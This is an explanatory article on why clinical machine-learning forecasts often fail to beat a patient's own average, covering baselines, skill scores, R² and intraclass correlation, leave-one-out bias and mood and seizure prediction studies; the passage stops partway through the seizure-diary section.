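# Why machine-learning forecasts in medicine often fail to beat a patient's average, and how to test for it

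## Forecasts, averages and measures of error

A clinical forecast is an estimate of a patient's future health, such as next week's depression score, tomorrow's blood pressure, or the chance of a seizure within a day. Researchers increasingly produce these forecasts with machine learning, in which a program fits a rule to past records instead of following one that a person wrote. Many of these models are no more accurate than a guess that the patient will be at his or her usual level. Whether a model beats a simple guess depends on what it forecasts, which guess it is compared with, and how the researchers measure its errors.

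Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, describe a clinical prediction model as a way to calculate a prediction for an individual from their characteristics. The prediction may be a continuous value, such as blood pressure, or the probability of an event, often by a stated time. The characteristics are called predictors, or in other papers covariates or features. The outcome is what the model forecasts.

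Developers first train the model on records that contain both the predictors and the outcome. An algorithm adjusts the model until its estimates lie close to the recorded outcomes. Developers then test the model on other records, because every dataset contains some random variation, and a flexible model will fit that variation along with any real pattern. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* warns that this overfitting makes a model's accuracy on its training data look too good, particularly when the dataset is small. One example in Riley and colleagues' guide, a model for the risk of death within 30 days of a heart attack, was trained on 2,188 patients and tested on 38,642 others from the same study. Researchers with fewer data often use cross-validation. They cut the data into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth,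 and repeat until each part has served once as the test.

### Three different tasks

*The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition* (Mansmann and Ön, 2025) defines validation as showing that a model works for patients other than those whose data produced it. This definition fits the heart attack model, but it fits less well when a model forecasts the same people whose earlier records it was trained on.

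Several studies forecast a known patient's next value. *When Copying Is Hard to Beat* (2026) forecasts 45 items on a hospital form one day ahead, including diagnostic judgments and signs of organ dysfunction. *Optimising antibiotic switching via forecasting of patient physiology* (2026) forecasts hospital measurements over the next 12 hours, and *Forecasting mental states in schizophrenia using digital phenotyping data* uses data from patients' phones. Such studies need a clear forecast time, which is when the forecast is issued. The forecast may not use any information from after that time. This is easy to get wrong. In *When Copying Is Hard to Beat*, the hospital form has a fixed daily reference time, and the usual window of physiological data overlaps the interval that the next form describes.

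Predicting the level of a new patient is a different problem, because the patient has no past scores to average. A clinic might want to estimate a new referral's symptom score from age, diagnosis and medical history, when the only averages available are other people's. A model can do well here by separating severely ill patients from mildly ill ones, even if it cannot predict whether any one of them will be better or worse next week.

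A third group of studies uses sensors to estimate a person's current state rather than forecast a future one. *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data*, a recent example, collected 23,812 short questionnaires from 245 people with depression, trained models on 195 of those people and tested them on the other 50. Using phone and watch data from windows of 15 minutes to 3 hours, the models did better than chance on 12 of 15 questions. This is evidence of some signal in the sensor data, but it doesn't show whether the estimates would be more accurate than each person's own average answer. That comparison is stricter and requires a few earlier answers from the person.

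### The simple forecasts

A baseline is a simple forecast that a model must beat to show that it has learned something useful. An invented patient who rates her symptoms once a week on a scale from 0 to 20 can illustrate the common baselines. Her first five scores (11, 13, 11, 18 and 12) are training data, and her next five (12, 15, 11, 14 and 12) are test data. The average score over all patients in the training data is 7.

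- The **population mean** gives every patient the average of all patients: here 7, every week.
- The **personal mean** gives each patient his or her own past average: here 13.
- The **last-value forecast**, also called persistence, repeats the latest value. For the five test weeks it gives 12, 12, 15, 11 and 14.
- A **moving average** takes the patient's average over a recent window. Daily data might call for the last 90 days. A window of three weeks will do here.

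How the outcome changes over time determines whether the latest value or the average is harder to beat. The task also limits which baselines can be used. *HEARTS* (2026), a benchmark of health time series for language models, uses the population mean as its baseline for translating one kind of signal into another, and the input signal's own mean for forecasting how that signal continues.

### Why averages make good guesses

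Suppose a forecaster must give one fixed number, c, for a whole series of values. The average squared error of that guess equals the variance of the series plus the squared difference between c and the mean. The variance does not depend on c, and the second term is zero only when c is the mean, so the mean minimises the average squared error.

For absolute error the answer is the median, the middle value. If more values lie above c than below it, moving c up a little shortens more distances than it lengthens, and the total keeps falling until equal numbers lie on each side. If only exact hits count, the best guess is the mode, the most frequent value, since a fixed guess is right exactly as often as that value occurs. The patient's first five scores have a different mean, median and mode, and each wins on its own measure:

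| Fixed guess | Total squared error | Total absolute error | Exact hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (mean) | 34 | 10 | 1 |
| 12 (median) | 39 | 9 | 1 |
| 11 (mode) | 54 | 10 | 2 |

The same results hold for a forecaster who uses predictors to narrow the range of likely values. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulates a volatile asset price to show what happens when the forecast does not match the error measure. One forecaster knows the process that generates the prices and always issues the true mean, while another always forecasts 0.05. The first has a much lower squared error (5.07 against 7.61) but a slightly higher absolute error (0.97 against 0.96). Symptom scores, like these prices, are often lopsided, so a study that reports absolute error should include each patient's median among its baselines. Otherwise a model can beat the personal mean merely by being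 closer to the median.

A yes-or-no outcome can be coded as 1 for a week with the event and 0 for a week without it. The mean is then the event rate, the share of weeks in which the event happened. By the argument above, this rate is the best fixed probability under squared error, so it is the matching baseline for a model that predicts probabilities. For a model that only answers yes or no, the baseline is the mode, which for a rare event means always answering "no". DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017) point out in *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning* that such a guess is usually correct but medically useless. If the event occurs on one day in a hundred, the guess is right 99% of the time. *When is the mode functional the Bayes classifier?* (2017) adds that the most probable answer is the best one only if all mistakes are equally serious, which is seldom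 true in medicine.

### Measuring the error of a symptom forecast

Now suppose a model forecasts 14, 13, 13, 12 and 12 for the patient's five test weeks. It misses the observed scores by 2, 2, 2, 2 and 0 points. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the miss, 1.6 points. The mean squared error is the average of the squared misses, 3.2. Its square root, the root mean squared error (RMSE), is 1.79 points. RMSE is in the same units as the scores but gives large misses more weight than MAE does.

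None of these numbers is good or bad by itself. A skill score supplies the comparison. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* defines it as the gain in accuracy over a reference forecast, as a proportion of the gain that a perfect forecast would bring. Since a perfect forecast has no error, this comes to

skill score = 1 − (error of the model ÷ error of the baseline).

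A value of 0 means the forecast did no better than the baseline, 1 means a perfect forecast, and a negative value means the baseline did better. The invented patient's forecasts compare as follows when measured by mean squared error.

| Forecast | MAE | RMSE | Skill against population mean | Skill against personal mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1.60 | 1.79 | 0.91 | −0.45 |
| Population mean (7) | 5.80 | 5.98 | 0 | −15.27 |
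| Personal mean (13) | 1.40 | 1.48 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Personal median (12) | 1.20 | 1.67 | 0.92 | −0.27 |
| Last value | 2.40 | 2.76 | 0.79 | −2.45 |
| Three-week moving average | 1.47 | 1.51 | 0.94 | −0.03 |

R², probably the most familiar measure of fit, is a skill score of this kind. Textbooks usually introduce it as the share of the variance that a model explains. It is calculated as 1 minus the ratio of the model's mean squared error to that of a forecast that always gives the average. An ordinary regression cannot score below zero on its training data, but it can on new data. Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample R²*, therefore define R² on new data as a comparison between the model and the training mean, where a negative value means that the mean predicted better.

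Everything then depends on whose mean goes into the formula. The model in the table has an R² of 0.91 if the reference is the average of all patients and −0.45 if it is the patient's own. Both figures are correct. A study that pools many patients and applies the usual formula gets the first kind, and so credits the model for the fact that this patient is generally more ill than others, which her past scores already showed. (DeMasi and colleagues subtract where a skill score divides: their "user lift", the personal mean's error minus the model's, is −0.31 points of RMSE here.)

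The personal mean is an estimate, so its expected error is larger than the true mean's. Hawinkel and colleagues show that a mean computed from n independent values has an expected squared error on new data of (n + 1)/n times the variance. That is 20% more than the true mean's error with five past scores, and 2% more with fifty.

### Measuring the error of a probability

A bad week is one with a score of 14 or more. The patient had one bad week in the first five, so her event rate is 0.2. She had two more during the test, in its second and fourth weeks. For the test weeks, a second model gives the probabilities of a bad week as 0.8, 0.9, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6.

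The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the mean squared error of such probabilities, with the outcome written as 1 or 0. The model scores 0.27 and a constant forecast of 0.2 scores 0.28, so the model's skill score is only 0.04. A baseline matters even more for the Brier score than for RMSE, because the Brier score is small for rare events even when the model has no skill. A forecast that always gives the true event rate scores 0.25 for an event that happens half the time and 0.09 for one that happens a tenth of the time.

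*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains the area under the ROC curve (AUC) through pairs of cases, one with the event and one without. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the model gave the higher probability to the case with the event. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The patient's two bad weeks and three other weeks make six pairs. The model orders five of them correctly, for an AUC of 0.83.

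The model's AUC looks far better than its skill score of 0.04 because the AUC depends only on how the model ranks the weeks. It ranks them well, but its probabilities average 0.7 when only 40% of the weeks were bad. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged. Within a single patient, a constant forecast such as the event rate ties on every pair and has an AUC of 0.5. Across patients with different event rates, forecasting each patient's own rate can give a much higher AUC.

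### The habit of weather forecasters

Skill scores come from meteorology, where they are needed because a forecaster in a desert can be right nearly every day by predicting sunshine. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research gives persistence and climatology, the long-term average, as the usual references. The Climate Prediction Center's *Skill Score Explanation* says that the standard is often a 30-year average. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, reported general agreement that the more accurate of the naive methods should serve as the reference. A verification standard for long-range forecasts on the Met Office's website includes the error of climatology in the core results, alongside the error of the forecast.

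Meteorologists have also shown that comparing forecasts with the wrong average can make them look skilful. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagined two islands, one warm and one cold, where the best possible forecast is each island's long-run probability of a warm day. These forecasts have no skill on either island. But when Hamill and Juras pooled the days from both islands and used one common average as the reference, the measured skill rose as the two climates moved apart. If the islands' mean temperatures lie one standard deviation above and below the threshold for a warm day, the chances of a warm day are 84% and 16%, and forecasting those chances gives a Brier skill score of about 0.47 and an AUC of 0.84. If the islands were patients, a model that had learned only who is usually ill would get the same scores.

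Medicine has no equally settled habit. The measures that Van Calster and colleagues consider essential include the AUC and a check of whether a model leads to better decisions than treating everyone or no one. They do not include a comparison with the patient's own average. That is reasonable for their main case, a single diagnosis per person, but it gives little guidance for repeated measurements, where practice varies. *Practical approaches in evaluating validation and biases of machine learning* tests simple forecasts from the user's last answer, the user's own average and the average of all users. DeMasi and colleagues reviewed studies that track mood and stress and found that about 77% made comparisons that ignored the patient's usual state.

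## How much patients differ from each other and from themselves

The invented patient's model had an R² of 0.91 against the average of all patients and −0.45 against her own average. The size of such a gap depends on how much patients' usual levels differ from each other, relative to how much each patient varies around their own. If patients differ a lot and change little, a model can have a high R² without forecasting any patient's changes.

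### Splitting the variance

For example, one patient might score 5 and 15 in alternate weeks, and another 25 and 35. Their personal means are 10 and 30, and the population mean is 20. The four scores lie 15, 5, 5 and 15 points from the population mean, so the total variance is (225 + 25 + 25 + 225) ÷ 4 = 125.

Each distance from the population mean is the sum of two steps. The score of 35, for example, is 5 points above its patient's mean, which is itself 10 points above the population mean. The square of such a sum is the two squares plus twice their product. The products cancel when added up over a patient's scores, because deviations from an average always sum to zero. This leaves

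total variance = between-patient variance + within-patient variance.

The between-patient variance is the variance of the personal means, here 100. The within-patient variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their own patient's mean, here 25. The intraclass correlation is the between-patient share of the total:

intraclass correlation = between-patient variance ÷ (between-patient variance + within-patient variance).

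For these two patients, the ratio is 100 ÷ 125 = 0.80. It would be 0 if everyone had the same usual level, and 1 if nobody ever changed.

*Putting the individual into reliability* describes the coefficient as measuring how similar one person's data points are relative to the differences between people. Psychologists want a high value when they check that a questionnaire gives consistent answers on a retest, but a high value is a reason for caution when judging a forecast, because it means a large part of the variance is easy to explain.

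Within-patient variation can contain both real change and measurement error. A study's design can sometimes rule one of them out. *A New Pipeline for the Normalization and Pooling of Metabolomics Data* calculated the intraclass correlation from portions of a single blood sample that laboratories had measured twice, so any difference within a person came from the measurement. Weekly symptom scores may also differ because the patient changed from one week to the next.

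### The score of a forecast that never changes

Suppose a forecaster knows each patient's true mean and forecasts it every week: always 10 for the first patient and always 30 for the second. The mean squared error is then the within-patient variance, 25. The population mean's squared error is the total variance, 125. The R² against the population mean is therefore

R² = 1 − (within-patient variance ÷ total variance) = intraclass correlation,

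which is 1 − 25 ÷ 125 = 0.80. The forecasts also have a correlation of 0.89 with the scores, and a scatter plot of the two would look impressive. Yet the skill against the personal mean is exactly zero, because the forecast is the personal mean. It misses by 5 points every single week, although these scores follow a pattern that a child could continue.

No forecast that stays fixed for each patient can do better than this. If the fixed forecast differs from the patient's mean, the squared difference adds to the error, as with the constant c in the previous section. So a model that uses only stable facts, such as age, sex and diagnosis, cannot have an R² above the intraclass correlation. Coming close to that limit would be a real achievement for new patients with no past scores, but when past scores are on file, averaging them is enough to get the same R².

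The ceiling depends heavily on whom a study recruits. Between-patient variance is larger in a sample that runs from healthy volunteers to hospital patients than in a clinic for moderately depressed adults. The table below keeps the within-patient variance at 25, so a forecast of each patient's true mean always has an RMSE of 5 points, but its R² varies from 0.50 to 0.94. The last two columns describe a different model with a published R² of 0.80 in each sample.

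| Between-patient variance | R² of the true personal means | RMSE of a model with R² = 0.80 | That model's skill against the personal mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.50 | 3.2 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 400 | 0.94 | 9.2 | −2.40 |

The last column comes from a formula that a reader can apply to published results:

skill against the personal mean = (R² − intraclass correlation) ÷ (1 − intraclass correlation).

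An R² of 0.80 is excellent in the first sample, worthless in the second and poor in the third. If a paper reports R² without the intraclass correlation, or another measure of how well the personal mean predicts, readers cannot tell which of these describes its result.

The same arithmetic works for yes-or-no outcomes under the Brier score, with each patient's event rate in place of the mean. For the two imaginary islands of the previous section, the chances of a warm day (84% and 16%) lie 0.3413 above and below 0.5 before rounding, so the variance between the islands is 0.3413², or about 0.1165. Dividing this by the total variance of 0.25 gives the islands' skill score of 0.47.

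In practice nobody knows a patient's true mean, which complicates estimating the intraclass correlation. Averages of a few scores vary more between patients than the true means do. The extra variance equals the within-patient variance divided by the number of scores per patient. With five scores per patient and a within-patient variance of 25, a between-patient variance of 100 would look like 105. Researchers usually correct for this with a mixed-effects model, which estimates the two variances together. *The coefficient of determination R2 and intra-class correlation coefficient* (Nakagawa, Johnson and Schielzeth, 2017) extends the estimates of both R² and the intraclass correlation to outcomes such as counts, where the usual formulas do not apply directly.

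The second concerns when a patient's own mean forecasts better than the population mean. As the previous section explained, a personal mean from n independent past scores has an expected squared error of (n + 1)/n times the within-patient variance. The population mean's expected squared error is the total variance. The personal mean therefore does better when n is larger than the within-patient variance divided by the between-patient variance. In the example that ratio is 0.25, so a single past score is enough. More generally, one past score forecasts better than the population mean whenever the intraclass correlation is above 0.5.

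### Stress, happiness and phone location

DeMasi and colleagues tried to predict people's moods from phone location data, to see whether standard methods could beat guessing that each person feels the way they usually do. Their paper appears to be the first systematic statement of this problem in medical machine learning.

The researchers used two public datasets. StudentLife followed students at an American university for a semester and asked them daily about stress, on a five-point scale. Of the 48 students with accessible data, 15 had at least 30 days with both a stress rating and 35 or more location readings. Friends and Family followed people connected with another American university, along with their families, and recorded happiness on a nine-point scale and stress on a seven-point scale. Of its 116 participants, 31 had enough data. When someone gave several ratings in a day, the researchers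 averaged them.

The location readings became about 15 predictors for each day. An algorithm first grouped each person's readings into at most 20 regular places. The place where the person spent most of the time between 11 pm and 6 am counted as home, and the main place between 11 am and 4 pm as work. The predictors then included

- the share of the day spent moving, and the average speed;
- the share of the day spent at home and at work;
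- the number of places visited, and how evenly the person divided the day among them;
- the size of the smallest circle containing all the day's positions;
- several measures of how typical the day was for that person.

The owners of the Friends and Family dataset had distorted its coordinates to protect participants' privacy, so the researchers could only approximate these predictors along one dimension.

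The researchers tried to predict the day's average rating and whether it lay beyond a threshold, such as "a little stressed". For the ratings they used lasso and elastic net, two kinds of linear regression that pull the weights of unhelpful predictors towards zero. For the yes-or-no task they used logistic regression, support vector machines and random forests. They trained some models on everyone's data (population models) and others on one person's data alone (personal models). They tested the models with leave-one-out cross-validation, holding out one day at a time.

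The personal models had much lower errors than the population mean and the population models. By the standards of most papers, that would have been a success. The modelling was not unusually bad either, since the errors on the yes-or-no task were within 6% of those in earlier studies.

### User lift

DeMasi and colleagues calculated each person's user lift, which is the personal baseline's error minus the model's. A positive lift means that the model predicted that person better than the baseline did. For ratings, the error is RMSE and the baseline is the person's mean. For yes-or-no answers, the error is the percentage of days predicted incorrectly and the baseline is the person's most frequent answer.

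The researchers recommend reporting the spread of user lift over all participants as well as its average, and testing whether the average is above zero. The spread matters because people differ in how much they vary. Suppose a model cuts a volatile patient's RMSE from 8 to 7 points and raises a steady patient's from 2 to 2.5. The average lift is 0.25 points, which sounds like a small benefit to everyone, although the steady patient's forecasts have become a quarter worse. A pooled error hides this even more thoroughly, since the volatile patient contributes most of it. (Researchers who forecast epileptic seizures face the same choice between pooling all patients and scoring each one separately.)

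These results are for the best personal model in each task. Errors are percentages of days for the yes-or-no task and points of RMSE for the ratings.

| Data and outcome | Task | Model | Baseline error | Model error | Average user lift | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StudentLife, stress | Yes or no | Logistic regression | 29.19% | 29.09% | 0.10 | 0.481 |
| Friends and Family, happiness | Yes or no | Support vector machine | 16.51% | 18.67% | −2.17 | 0.967 |
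| Friends and Family, stress | Yes or no | Support vector machine | 25.17% | 23.35% | 1.82 | 0.240 |
| StudentLife, stress | Rating | Elastic net | 0.75 | 0.78 | −0.03 | 0.988 |
| Friends and Family, happiness | Rating | Elastic net | 0.81 | 0.83 | −0.02 | 0.999 |
| Friends and Family, stress | Rating | Elastic net | 1.10 | 1.13 | −0.03 | 1.000 |

The p-value is the probability of an average lift at least this large if the models had no real advantage. Only a small p-value would be evidence for the models, and none of these is small. The largest lift, 1.82 percentage points, is one more correctly predicted day in 55. DeMasi and colleagues write at one point that their more careful model "at least adds something", but their table does not support even this.

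Participants' moods changed little from day to day compared with the differences between participants. For some mood measures, each participant's own mean explained over 80% of the variance in the whole group, an intraclass correlation of about 0.8. A model that beats the population mean on such data may have learned only which participants are usually cheerful.

### What earlier studies had compared their models with

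DeMasi and colleagues then searched Google Scholar to find out how common the problem was. They looked for papers since 2010 that used sensor data to predict repeated self-reports of mood, stress or similar states. They left out studies with only one survey per person, because a personal baseline needs several.

Only about 23% of the papers reported a personal baseline, so readers of the other 77% or so could not calculate user lift. That 77% is the paper's best-known number, and it is easy to misquote. In places the paper describes these studies as having compared their models with a population baseline, but by its own breakdown only about half of all the papers reported one, so some reported no baseline at all. It is safer to say only that roughly 77% gave no personal baseline.

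Where the reviewers could make the comparison, the models typically had only slightly lower errors than the personal baseline, and some had higher errors, even though the reviewers counted only the best model from each paper. Most papers reported averages over all participants, which can hide people for whom the model predicted worse than the baseline. The reviewers found only one study that had tested the improvement across individuals, by Asselbergs and colleagues in 2016, and its models were no better than each person's historical average.

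The models in the 77% were not compared with the personal mean, so the review does not show whether they failed, and some may well have beaten it. The comparison matters because people's answers in this field vary so little that it often determines whether a model succeeds.

### Were the models worse than the mean?

The table does not establish that the three regression models are worse than the personal mean, even though all three have a negative user lift with p-values close to 1. The researchers state that they calculated the personal baselines over the entire dataset, so each person's average included the day being predicted, whereas the models were trained without that day.

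The first five scores of the invented patient (11, 13, 11, 18 and 12) show how much this matters. Their mean is 13, which is 5 points below the score of 18. The mean of the other four scores is 11.75, which is 6.25 points below it. Leaving out the score being predicted multiplies the error by 5/4, whichever of the five scores it is. For any n scores, the factor is n/(n − 1).

This is a special case of a general rule for linear regression, which *Designing for Prediction* (Tipton, 2026) uses. The error on a held-out observation equals the ordinary error divided by one minus the observation's leverage, which measures how strongly that observation pulls the fitted line towards itself. If the model is only an average, each observation has a leverage of 1/n, which gives the factor n/(n − 1).

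Participants needed at least 30 days of data. For someone with exactly 30 days, a model that always predicted the mean of its training data would have an RMSE 30/29 times the baseline's, or 3.4% higher. The table shows the three baselines multiplied by this factor.

| Outcome | Personal mean, all days included | Personal mean, tested day left out | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| StudentLife, stress | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
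| Friends and Family, happiness | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Friends and Family, stress | 1.10 | 1.14 | 1.13 |

The deficits disappear. Hawinkel and colleagues' formula for the error of a mean on new data gives the same 3.4%. The factor would be smaller for participants with more days of data. At 60 days it is 1.7%, which would account for roughly half of the gaps. The remaining gaps are 0.01 to 0.02 points on scales of five to nine points, and rounding alone could produce much of that.

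The correction also explains the strange p-values. When a penalised regression has no useful predictors, its predictions shrink towards the mean of its training data. Every participant then gets a small negative lift, because leaving a day out always moves the training mean away from that day's value. When nearly everyone's lift is slightly below zero, a test for positive lift returns a p-value close to 1, even if the models made no one's forecasts worse.

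Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, show that this artefact is general. They fitted linear regressions to random data, for which a fair test should give an R² of zero, and leave-one-out gave a median of −0.016. For an average of only 30 values, the factor above implies −0.07. The effect on AUC can be much larger. Logistic regressions trained on random labels had an average AUC of 0.23, compared with 0.5 for coin tossing. Because of the leak, a rule that ignored the predictors and gave the negative of the training average ranked every case correctly.

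Their remedy is to remove one more case from the training data, chosen to move the training average back towards that of the whole dataset. In the regression experiment, this reduced the bias but did not eliminate it (the median R² rose to −0.009). Someone who only wants to compare a model with the personal mean can more easily put the mean through the same leave-one-out procedure.

In the yes-or-no rows, leaving out one day changes a person's most frequent answer only if the two answers are almost tied. With baseline errors of 17% to 29%, that was probably true of few participants, so the correction does not explain the lift of −2.17 points for happiness. A test in the opposite direction would give a p-value of about 0.03, which is weak evidence because happiness is the most extreme of the three yes-or-no rows. The support vector machine may have overfitted in that row.

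DeMasi and colleagues also tried several methods and presented the one with the lowest error on the test days, which tends to make a model look better than it is. The personal models still showed no measurable improvement over the personal mean. With 15 and 31 participants, the study could have missed a small benefit, and distorted coordinates may have made the models less accurate. The results support the finding that the models were no better than the personal mean, but not that they were worse.

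### Small gains in a second group of students

A companion study, *Well-Being Tracking via Smartphone-Measured Activity and Sleep* (2017), had a slightly more hopeful result. DeMasi, Feygin and colleagues recruited 106 undergraduates for eight weeks, and 53 of them supplied enough data. An app prompted them four times a day to rate their mood and energy on nine-point scales, and it sampled the phone's motion sensor for three seconds every five minutes. The models used only five predictors: estimated sleep duration, daytime activity, how still the phone was at night, the day of the week and the day of the study.

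One task was to predict whether a student's mood or energy on a given day would fall below that student's own median. Since the median is the student's own, knowing who is usually cheerful doesn't help. The personal models were wrong less often than a baseline that always predicted the student's most common answer, by an average of 5.4 percentage points for mood and 4.9 for energy. Both improvements were statistically significant. When predicting the ratings themselves, the models reduced RMSE by an average of 0.026 points for mood, which was not clearly above zero (p = 0.08), and 0.048 points for energy, which was statistically significant (p = 0.01).

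Results varied widely between students. For mood, the change in error ranged from a fall of 35 percentage points for one student to a rise of 22 for another. With about 39 days of data per student, some of that spread is chance, but a user of such an app could not know whether the model was reducing or increasing their error. Part of the gain may also have little to do with sleep or activity. The models used the day of the study as a predictor, so they could follow a slow change in mood over the semester, which a moving average could also have done.

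Demasi (2019), in *Evaluation of Methods for Data-Driven Tools that Empower Mental Health Professionals*, later asked which people an algorithm can and cannot predict. On average, four kinds of model were 1.5% to 5.2% less accurate than a constant guess for each person. How much a person's location varied was related to whether phone data could beat that guess. Demasi concludes that correlations between phone data and well-being exist but are often too weak for reliable prediction. Together with the companion study, this suggests that the signal is real but so small that detecting it depends on the choice of predictors and models.

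None of these participants came from a clinical sample, as the researchers acknowledge. DeMasi and colleagues think people with mood disorders might vary more from day to day than the general public, which would make beating the population mean less misleading. That is plausible, but it concerns only within-patient variance. A clinic whose patients range from full recovery to severe depression will also have more between-patient variance than a class of students, and the intraclass correlation depends on the ratio of the two. An R² of 0.80 could therefore be much more informative for one group of patients than for another with the same diagnosis. A clinic can calculate the intraclass correlation before anyone trains a model, because the calculation needs only repeated scores from the patients concerned.

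## Choosing the simple forecast to beat

The personal mean was the right comparison for moods that stayed near each person's usual level, but for other outcomes it can be far too easy to beat. A patient's weight yesterday is an excellent forecast of today's weight, whereas an average over the past five years could be several kilograms off. For the invented patient's weekly scores, the personal mean was the better forecast, with a mean squared error of 2.2, compared with 7.6 for repeating her latest score.

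### The mean, the last value and a mix of the two

Which of the two forecasts is better depends on how closely successive values resemble each other. Suppose a patient's daily values vary around a mean μ with variance σ², and neither changes over time. Let ρ be the correlation between one day's value and the next. It is close to 1 if a high day nearly always follows a high day, and 0 if today's value doesn't help predict tomorrow's.

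A forecast of μ misses by tomorrow's deviation from the mean, so its expected squared error is σ². The last-value forecast misses by the difference between today's deviation and tomorrow's. The square of that difference is the sum of the two squares, which average σ² each, minus twice the product, which averages ρσ². The expected squared error is therefore

2σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

The last value's expected squared error is smaller than σ², the expected squared error of the patient's mean, only if ρ, the correlation between one day and the next, is above 0.5. If the days are unrelated, the last value has twice the squared error of the mean, because today's random deviation adds to tomorrow's.

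A forecaster can also start from the mean and add a share w of today's deviation from it. The expected squared error is then σ²(1 − 2wρ + w²), which reaches its minimum of σ²(1 − ρ²) when w equals ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, for example, a patient who is 6 points above the mean today should get a forecast 3 points above it for tomorrow.

In practice the forecaster has to estimate the mean from a limited number of days. The table gives the expected squared errors as multiples of σ². The moving-average rows assume that the correlation is ρ after one day, ρ² after two, ρ³ after three, and so on.

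| Forecast | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True mean | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Last value | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Average of the last 7 days | 1.13 | 1.06 | 0.46 |
| Average of the last 30 days | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.87 |
| Average of the last 90 days | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Best mix of true mean and last value | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.19 |

At a correlation of 0.2, a seven-day average is 13% less accurate than the true mean, and a 90-day average is only 1% less accurate. At a correlation of 0.9, the seven-day average is much more accurate than the true mean, and the last value is more accurate still, because a run of high values usually continues.

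The mix matters most in the middle column, where the mean and the last value are equally accurate and the mix has a skill of 0.25 against both. A model with the latest value and the patient's past average among its predictors can learn this mix without learning anything from its other predictors. If its published skill against the personal mean is no higher than ρ², the mix is enough to explain it. Murphy considered the same combination in a 1992 meteorology paper on reference forecasts.

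The mix is also useful when the correlation is negative. The patient in the previous section who scored 5 and 15 in alternate weeks has a correlation of −1 between successive scores. The last-value forecast misses by 10 points every week and the mean misses by 5, but the mix reverses the last score's deviation from the mean, so it is always right.

The best baseline can change with the length of the forecast. If the correlation is 0.9 from one day to the next and is multiplied by 0.9 for each further day, it is 0.53 after six days and 0.48 after seven. The last value is then the better baseline up to six days ahead, and the mean is better after that.

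None of this holds for a patient whose usual level changes. If a new medicine lowers a score by 6 points, a 90-day average is still 4 points too high a month later. An average does even worse when a score keeps falling. If the score drops by the same amount at each visit, the last value misses the next one by one visit's decline, while the average of the past nine visits misses it by five times as much. For Alzheimer's disease, a fair baseline may therefore need a slope for each patient, which a mixed-effects model can supply. In intensive care, where many entries on a daily form seldom change, copying the previous day's entry can be hard to beat.

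### Last answers and averages in seven datasets

*Practical approaches in evaluating validation and biases of machine learning* tests simple forecasts on seven datasets from four health apps whose users repeatedly answered the same questionnaire. The task was to predict the category of one answer on a user's next questionnaire. One forecast repeated the user's last answer. Another, which the paper calls the average, gave the median or the most common of the user's earlier answers.

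| Dataset | Outcome | Median gap between questionnaires | Better simple forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corona Check | Covid status, from symptoms and contacts | 8 hours | Last answer |
| TrackYourTinnitus | Distress from tinnitus | 11 hours | Last answer |
| UNITI | Burden of tinnitus | 24 hours | Last answer |
| Corona Health, stress | Ability to manage stress | 7.0 days | Last answer |
| Corona Health, adolescents | Dejection | 7.3 days | User's average |
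| Corona Health, adults' mental health | Level of depression | 7.5 days | User's average |
| Corona Health, adults' physical health | Limits on daily life from pain | 14.0 days | User's average |

The last answer won in the datasets with the shortest gaps and the average won in those with the longest, as expected if the correlation fades with time. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because the datasets also differ in their questions and users, and nothing important changes between 7.0 and 7.3 days. The study also scored categories with the F1 score, which combines how often a predicted category is right with what share of its cases the model finds. The threshold of 0.5 applies to squared error and may differ for F1.

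The researchers compared the simple forecasts with untuned random forests, each of which combined the votes of 100 decision trees. They ranked eight approaches on each dataset. The average rank was 3.29 for the user's last answer and 3.57 for the user's average. The forest averaged 2.29 or 3.57, depending on how the researchers cross-validated it, though the model was nearly the same in both cases. The ranking penalized unstable results in cross-validation, and one way of dividing the data made the results look more stable than the other.

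When the researchers tested on five random sets of users instead of the newest users, the forest ranked better than the last answer under both methods, at 1.57 and 3.06 against 3.46. Overall, the two forecasts seem close. The forest might have done better with tuning or more information. It predicted each answer from only the user's current questionnaire, so it could not combine the latest answer with the user's average. The two forecasts that ignored who the user was came last by a wide margin, at 6.86 and 7.71.

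### A neural network for seizure diaries

In epilepsy research, the choice of baseline has changed conclusions about whole families of models. These models usually forecast whether a patient will have at least one seizure in the next 24 hours. The formulas above also hold for yes-or-no outcomes under the Brier score, with p(1 − p) as the variance for an event rate of p. If seizures occur at random on 10% of days, a constant forecast of 0.1 scores 0.09, while repeating the previous day's outcome scores 0.18. The natural baseline is therefore the patient's recent seizure rate.

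Seizure Tracker is a free website and phone app in which people with epilepsy record their seizures. Daniel Goldenholz, a neurologist in Boston, and colleagues trained a neural network on data from 3,806 of its users. The network's forecasts were more accurate than random ones when tested on past diaries. *Prospective validation of a seizure diary forecasting falls short* (Goldenholz, Eccleston and colleagues, 2024) then tested the unchanged network on new patients. Of 46 recruits, 25 supplied enough data. The researchers surveyed patients each week about whether their diaries were complete. The network used seizure counts from the past 84 days to make each daily forecast, and issued up to 57 forecasts per patient.

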